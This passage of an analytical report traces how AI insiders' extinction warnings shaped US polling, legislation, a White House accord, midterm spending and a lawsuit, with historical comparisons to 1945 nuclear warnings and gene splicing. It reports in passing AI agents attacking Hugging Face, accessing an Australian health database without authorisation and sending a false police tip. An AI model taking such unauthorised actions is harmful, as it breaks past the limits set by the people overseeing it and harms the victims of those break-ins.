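One difference was that colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account. A company can dismiss someone who resigns as disgruntled much more easily than it can a senior researcher who still works there. Axios reports that the warning became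 far more explosive once Hubinger endorsed it.

People outside the laboratories also interpreted Hubinger's figure of more than 10% differently. AI researchers can use such a number to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Axios compares it to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people read the post as a confession, while others saw it as fear marketing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

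Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Hinton resigned when most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, and data centres faced hardly any organised opposition in 2024. Three separate trackers found that public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe the worst about it.

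Sharma's resignation fits this explanation poorly, because it came just as opinion was turning and reached about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. The attack on Hugging Face fits the timing better, because it happened between the two resignations. But so did several other events, and there are too few resignations to tell which event mattered.

Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so each person who repeats it persuades others to repeat it too. A small early advantage, such as a share by a popular account, can decide which of two similar posts spreads widely. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

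Politicians from both parties responded within days. Cruz made his "scary as hell" remark, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on a ban on superintelligence. Elite-cue theory predicts that opinion moves furthest when cues from rival parties agree, so worry should have spread more easily that week.

### Believing in extinction without voting on it

Before Coxon resigned, many Americans already thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

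A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not rank it among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who held this belief and did rank AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who held it. Among everyone else, the figure was about one in 18. These ratios are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but people who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

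Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see it in their own lives. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans, and opinion moved quickly once the Court had ruled. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that opinion on AI would need a crisis to move in the same way.

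If people construct answers when a pollster asks, as Zaller's model holds, some of the 27% may have been recalling a film or a headline and might have answered differently the next day. "Likely" also gives no date, and someone who expects extinction in 300 years can reasonably care more about rent. Other voters may believe in the danger but think that no politician can prevent it, which would give them little reason to vote on it.

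American voters aren't alone in giving AI low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The foundation therefore advises campaigners to link AI to problems that people already rank highly.

### How the question changes the answer

Large majorities of Americans favour regulating AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The lowest figure came from a question about testing the most capable models for national security. The highest came when voters had to choose between mandatory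 safety standards and no regulation at all, with all responsibility left to users. Few people would find that second option attractive, and only 8% chose it.

A question about data centres shows the same effect more clearly. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred the ban. When the alternative included mandatory safeguards, 38% preferred the ban, which was worded the same way. The institute concludes that voters object to data centres without rules. That fits many of them, but 38% is still a large group, and safeguards on the models would not ease their concerns about noise, water and electricity bills.

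An advocacy group can publish accurate numbers and still choose questions that favor its position. The institute deserves credit for reporting the results for all eight wordings rather than only the 78%. Even the lowest figure is a majority, and pollsters that aren't advocacy groups find majorities too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

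The two polls differ on how much party matters. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences negligible, with Democrats and Republicans two to six points apart on its main safety questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Question wording probably explains much of the gap. Nearly everyone wants companies to stop AI from building biological weapons, but answers about what the government has done partly reflect views of Trump.

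Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump has, had she beaten him in 2024. Among Democrats, 73% said better, compared with 8% of Republicans. The gap between the parties grew from 24 points to 65 once the question named two politicians. People comparing politicians naturally favour their own side, and Annenberg did not randomly assign the questions. Still, the result gives some idea of how partisan the subject could become if the parties took clear, opposing positions.

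In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed at random in their aims, in who would enforce them and in whether they were national or international, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People chose regulations that put safety ahead of innovation about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference did not depend on whether someone leaned left or right, but it was stronger among people who saw AI as risky.

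A warning that makes people see AI as riskier might also make them want stricter rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly assign how risky people thought AI was, so a general tendency to be cautious may explain both people's fear of AI and their support for strict rules.

### Separating a warning from everything else

In 2019, the researchers Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman argued that public awareness of AI's threat to humanity might come more from what experts said than from actual incidents, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). That was a reasonable inference when there were hardly any incidents. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the public has had similar reasons to worry from both experts and events. People also worry about their jobs. In the Annenberg survey, about four in ten workers feared losing their job or having their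 hours cut because of AI.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of a warning, because random assignment rules out incidents, jobs and data centres as explanations. But they tested the effect of reading about extinction, and a headline that worried people might have worried them just as much with no famous name behind it. Coxon's resignation was a warning from a real insider that reached an enormous audience, but its effect is hard to isolate because there is no comparable group of people who missed it.

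Researchers could combine the strengths of polls and experiments by giving everyone the same warning, randomly attributed to Amodei, Hinton, a senator from either party or nobody, and interviewing them again a month later. In the second interview, they should ask people which issues matter most to them, since belief in the danger has so far had little connection with how much priority people give it.

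The best available way to measure the effect of a past warning is to find a poll that was under way at the time and compare people who answered just before the warning with those who answered just after. The Annenberg survey, The Argument's poll and the AI Policy Institute's all ended before the July attack, so they can serve only as baselines. If 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues before Coxon's post, 1,500 interviews on each side of it would usually be enough to detect a rise to 9%. The interviews would have to finish before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, only days after the post. Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of Coxon's post, Hubinger's endorsement and the senators' reactions, because most people heard about all of them in the same few days.

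## How warnings fed into policy decisions, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can poll thousands of voters, but a veto is one governor's decision and cannot be rerun under different conditions, so they study such decisions through process tracing. They first establish the order of events, since a warning cannot have caused a bill that a senator had already written. They then read the reasons that decision-makers gave, ideally in private messages as well as in speeches, and look for other causes that could have produced the same result.

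A warning must come before a decision to have influenced it, but many other events will have come before it too. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of necessary condition a "hoop test". He called evidence that would be very surprising under any rival explanation a "smoking gun". An example would be an email in which a senator tells her staff to start drafting a bill because of a speech she has just heard. Most of the emails and memos behind recent AI policy remain private, so outsiders can often show that a warning came first but rarely have direct evidence that it influenced the decision. The wording of a law can help, because people write different rules depending on what they fear.

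| Decision | Warning that preceded it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, and executives' meeting with the British prime minister | It never bound anyone |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Scientists and Musk urged the governor to sign | The governor has since signed milder laws |
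| Senate's removal of a bar on state AI laws, July 2025 | Amodei opposed the bar | Congress is still divided over state laws |
| Bipartisan Senate bill, September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | Senators have not agreed on a text |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow down | Voluntary, with its first deadline on 31 December |

### From the Senate hearing to Bletchley

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and suggested that a federal agency should license the most capable models. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed two weeks later. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to have their models tested before release. In October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.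 Two days later 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The American part of that sequence started too early for the warnings to have caused it. The White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and Vice President Harris called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft twelve days before Altman testified. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led to some kind of order without either warning.

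The warnings may have affected what went into Biden's executive order on AI. His officials set the reporting threshold above the computing power any developer was known to have used, which makes sense only if they were worried about future models. Most of the order, though, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers, none of which the extinction statement mentioned. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president had also become more concerned after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

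The evidence that warnings influenced policy is stronger for Britain. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government proposed light regulation that would favour innovation. On 24 May he met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Two weeks later he announced the AI safety summit, a change of emphasis from March. But Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, partly because of Brexit, so the executives may have given him a good reason to do what he already wanted to do.

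Very little of this lasted. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office. Only Congress could have made the rules last. The Biden administration asked it to, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and a bipartisan working group led by Senator Chuck Schumer recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said of the result in November 2026, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

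### Two fights over state laws

California came closest to a binding law on catastrophic AI risk. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write safety plans for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. After Wiener accepted amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

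Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Without dismissing the danger, he objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, when a small model in a risky setting might be just as harmful, and that it could give people "a false sense of security". His veto message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who was mainly protecting those companies could have written the same message, so his stated objections are weak evidence of why he vetoed the bill.

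The laws Newsom signed later are more informative. In 2025 he approved a milder law, endorsed by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their safety practices. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up independent bodies to assess frontier models by the start of 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse noted in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that neither law contains the "kill switch" SB 1047 would have required. Newsom was willing to act on warnings when companies could accept the result. Industry pressure therefore fits his veto of SB 1047 better than his complaint about small models does, since the 2025 law also singled out the largest developers.

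In Washington, the industry tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China's. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

His warning probably had little to do with that vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then turned against it, saying it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and creative artists. Republican governors didn't want to lose their powers. The margin also exaggerates the opposition to the bar, because once its supporters saw they would lose, they voted with the majority, including Cruz, who had championed it. The question of a bar came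 up again in every later negotiation over a federal law.

### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

By 2026, members of both parties were worried about AI, before any AI agent had attacked anyone. In April, lawmakers at a House roundtable discussed Anthropic's announcement that it would restrict its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could get past ordinary cyber defences. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. The discussion of Mythos was a fairly direct effect of the company's warning, since the lawmakers could not have known about the model otherwise. But lawmakers also asked about fake pornography, energy use and chatbots handling government data, and Eric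 Burlison of Missouri asked how districts could attract AI firms.

In June Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought he was reacting to cyber risks. The same month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill on frontier models. The order and the bill could not have been responses to the attack on Hugging Face, which took place in July.

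The attack gave officials a specific incident to investigate, with a victim, a date and a company that had to answer questions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent Altman 16 questions and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". The attack also led people to look for similar cases, and by November reporters had linked AI agents to unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Democrats now plan to investigate what companies disclosed about such incidents, and mandatory incident reporting has become a standard item in federal proposals. Mandatory reporting may have spread more easily than the idea of a pause because a senator can write a rule about reporting break-ins without deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

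Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. They announced it about a week before Coxon resigned, Common Dreams reported, so his warning can't have prompted it. The polling firm Data for Progress published a survey on the bill the day after his resignation, and must have done most of the interviews earlier. The survey found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show which part people liked, but the support was there before his post spread.

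### The Senate bill and Coxon's resignation

One decision has something close to a stated cause. Two days after Coxon resigned, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill. According to LaCasse, they said the bill was "motivated largely" by the resignation and could be ready the following week.

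Senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a legal "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Senators rarely write such an ambitious bill in two days, so they or their staff had probably been thinking about parts of it for months. If so, the resignation influenced when they acted more than what they proposed.

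OpenAI's lobbying could explain the timing equally well. On 9 September, the day between the resignation and Semafor's story, the company emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Overriding state laws also had nothing to do with Coxon's fears, and Cruz and much of the industry had already wanted it in 2025.

The anonymous sources were promoting a bill, so their testimony should only slightly raise a reader's estimate that the resignation was the main cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reader starts at 40%. If the resignation was the main cause, perhaps 80% of the time someone in the talks would say so. If it was not, they might still say so 40% of the time, because a frightened insider makes a better story than a lobbyist's email. The reader should then raise the estimate to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.24), or about 57%.

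The senators' talks lost momentum in less than three weeks. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that they had stopped and that no committee would act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The resignation may have started the talks, but the two parties did not agree on a text.

### The White House accord

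That same day Trump, who had rejected new guardrails earlier in the month, signed a one-page accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Each company promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use
- a team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of directors to oversee the rest

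Most of the accord's wording points to the summer's incidents, especially the attack on Hugging Face. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the companies' commitment to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies also mentioned biological and chemical threats. None of their four commitments concerns recursive self-improvement, jobs or the pace of development, which were the subjects of the executives' most prominent warnings.

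Amodei got something close to the first of his three steps, outside evaluation, but not a limit on speed. The accord does not require evaluators to work inside a company the way METR's do at Anthropic. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step". Since both men could sign it, it probably contains little that either would have refused to do anyway.

The accord also has few means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, though they accepted that "it may make sense to codify" the steps in law. Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move away from the June order, because it relies on the companies rather than on government scrutiny. Outsiders cannot properly compare the accord with the order. In September the White House had shared the details of the earlier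 system with only a handful of companies, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to see them.

The warnings and the attack made it awkward for Trump to do nothing, but they don't explain why he chose a voluntary arrangement. His own explanation is better. He regards the industry as essential to the American stock market and to competition with other countries, especially China, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Since he watches share prices, the fall in chipmakers' shares on the Monday after Amodei's essay would not have encouraged him to impose binding rules.

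After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and would adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" for the directors' committees to meet by then, in the statement quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time.

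### Money on both sides

Warnings reach legislators partly through campaign money. Two groups spent more than $110 million between them on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which supports stricter rules, received money from Anthropic and Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Marc Andreessen, who attacked the extinction warnings in 2023.

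| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. The two groups opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, though one race can't show that money for AI safety is wasted.

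That victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Brockman had already given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but OpenAI employees protested so strongly that he withdrew the second donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. Employees' worries about AI therefore changed a political decision without any public warning, by making an executive's donation embarrassing at work.

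OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, but its president, Brockman, had donated to a group working to keep rules light. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted a single mild federal law, in which case the donations would be decent evidence of how mild a law it wanted. Yeni Şafak names Brockman as OpenAI's signatory to the White House accord, but the Associated Press names Altman.

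Donors often did not get what they paid for. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two AI groups together. About $224 million of that went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). Money still buys access, though, and access is most useful to those who want to block legislation, because a bill has to pass both chambers and survive any presidential veto, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

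### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they will decide which bills reach a vote and which witnesses to summon. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

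Democrats cannot make law alone with those majorities. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they must find four Republicans there. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and, if everyone votes, up to 31 House Republicans. Trump's view therefore matters almost as much as it did before the election.

The midterm result is not clear evidence of how voters judged the executives' warnings. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so the figure does not separate voters who feared extinction from those who worried about electricity bills. The local ballots concerned data centres, not superintelligence. The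 president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, and this election took place amid a war and high energy prices.

The causes were hard to separate in William Lawrence's successful campaign for a House seat in Michigan. He won his party's nomination in August, partly on anger about data centres. In September, after Coxon's post, he added that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause on both AI models and data centres. The warning gave him a broader argument against data centres. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained that technology billionaires build bunkers while warning that what they are creating "risks human extinction". Voters who hear that may become angrier at the companies without becoming more afraid of AI. The influence of job losses is harder to trace. Casar named jobs first when he listed what the new House majority must protect, but the exit-poll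 question did not ask about them.

Legislators have so far moved fastest on everyday grievances. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power. No bill on catastrophic risk has come close to that level of agreement. The Senate bill would also change the rules for federal permits, so some senators may have had other reasons to support it.

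Congress may act even sooner on chip sales to China. In November Jensen Huang of Nvidia admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal strengthened a push in both parties to put tighter export controls in the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Amodei had asked for stricter controls in September, but if Congress passes them this month, it will be because of the scandal, not his warning. Competition with China, an argument against slowing AI down throughout these four years, has here become a reason to regulate the companies.

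The Democrats have several drafts on frontier models but no agreement. They have not decided whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a special committee on AI, which some incoming committee chairs oppose because they would lose influence. The executives' warnings appear most clearly in the draft by Representative Lori Trahan, who is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, to require companies to disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement. Few legislators would have thought of that without hearing from people inside the laboratories. Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes, so she may have to continue without a Republican partner.

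Cruz, a leading Republican, now speaks of "catastrophic risk" and hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing" it in the new Congress.

### The executives' words in court

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and then turns to the defendants' own warnings.

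They quote Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They cite Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Zuckerberg, the least alarmed of the group, who had written of the need to keep superintelligence under human control, and Anthropic's admission in its prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

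Courts usually allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, but some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Musk made his nine years before he founded xAI, so neither was speaking for the company now in court. The prospectus is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic approved its full text and had a legal duty to be accurate.

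Quotations can show at most that the companies knew of a danger, and the plaintiffs must also show that the companies broke the law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful or unfair business practices, and the groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face matter more here than any prediction, because they have already affected somebody's computers.

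The groups must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. They claim they had to divert staff and funds from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has some chance. Even if it succeeds, they would still be far from winning an order to halt five of the country's largest AI developers. A judge could find for the groups but order something much smaller, such as better containment during tests.

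Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives executives another reason to say less about AI's risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, told a British parliamentary committee in October that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal forecasts. His former colleague Steven Adler described resistance to calling the technology "dangerous" at all, as Koopman reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). A lawyer who has read the San Francisco complaint would probably also advise executives to say less. Legislators would then hear fewer warnings from the people who know most, unless the law required companies to report what they find.

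## Past warnings that were followed by rules: nuclear energy, gene splicing and ozone-destroying chemicals

Congress has yet to settle on a law for frontier AI, so it is too early to say what effect the executives' warnings had. Historians can check the outcomes of older warnings. In 1945 physicists warned about the atomic bomb, and in 1974 biologists warned about gene splicing and chemists warned about the gases in spray cans. Rules followed all three warnings, though they were rarely the rules the scientists had asked for.

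### The secret warnings of 1945

In June 1945, two months before the United States bombed Hiroshima, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, sent the War Department a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. It warned that unless countries agreed on international control, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. The scientists wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If an agreement looked unlikely, they preferred to delay even the demonstration so that the United States could increase its lead.

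Their forecasts were good. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had guessed 20 years. Their worst error was to underestimate how soon bombs would become more powerful. They expected a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, and the one that destroyed much of Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

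These scientists had nothing to sell, but they could lose their jobs. The Espionage Act barred them from showing the report to outsiders, so they could persuade only the few officials allowed to read it. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman on the bomb again found no alternative to using it.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then tried to reach Truman directly. In his first draft, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Szilard called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the president not to use them in the current phase of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder and accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

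Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to deal with Szilard, whom the FBI was already following. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, concludes that the lists were meant for retaliation.

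The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, and then only with eight changes that the Manhattan Project had demanded, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. By then people already knew what the bomb could do, so their alarm cannot have started with the report.

### Control of nuclear energy at home

Congress put atomic energy under government control less than a year after Hiroshima. The first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, would have created a commission of civilians and military officers, with up to ten years in prison for breaking its secrecy rules (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). Groves testified in favour. Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, accepted the bill with some misgivings, as did the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge protested (Atomic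 Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

The protesters could now speak in public, and they won much of the argument. Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would put civilians in charge. Groves opposed it, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak.

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It created a commission of five members who could hold no other job, gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb), and banned anyone else from producing or possessing it without permission. The scientists had campaigned for openness, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets.

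This is the clearest effect of the scientists' campaign, but it concerned who controlled the bomb. Nobody in Congress needed persuading that the bomb was dangerous. The law also didn't take a profitable business from anyone, since the government already owned the factories. DuPont, the chemical company that had run the main plutonium works for a fee of one dollar, left that September.

### Why international control failed

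The scientists mainly asked for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a panel that included Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric worked out how it might operate. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the panel unanimously rejected the obvious approach, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors.

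They objected that making fuel for power and making fuel for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector who finds a plant separating uranium learns little about what its owner intends. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question workers of every rank and try to catch people who might know more than they did. Governments that suspected one another of cheating would have a reason to cheat first.

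The panel proposed instead that an international authority own or run every dangerous activity. Inspection would then be much easier, because a plant built by anyone else would itself be evidence of a violation. The plan relied on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The panel also doubted that people would be able to reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

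Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, took the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons before setting up controls, so each side was asking the other to give up its protection first.

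On 30 December ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a newspaper report of that day. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the result meaningless. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained privately about Baruch's stubbornness, which may have lost him some goodwill.

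A more flexible negotiator would probably have failed too. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center study of Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway finds that Stalin followed the talks closely and approved a Soviet offer of permanent inspection in November 1946. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone made him an offer. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Stalin's commitment to the bomb is also a reason to doubt that demonstrating the weapon on a barren island would have prevented the arms race.

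Governments later settled for a weaker system. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that the world would probably need something like the agency for superintelligence. But the agency mostly inspects plants that governments own, which is close to the arrangement Oppenheimer's panel had rejected, and Iraq hid a bomb programme from it until after the 1991 Gulf War.

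### Gene splicing: researchers who stopped their own work

Recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, means joining DNA from different sources, often different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and he planned to put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In the summer of 1971 he described the work at a school in Sicily, where about 80 people argued about the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg postponed the *E. coli* step after other biologists objected.

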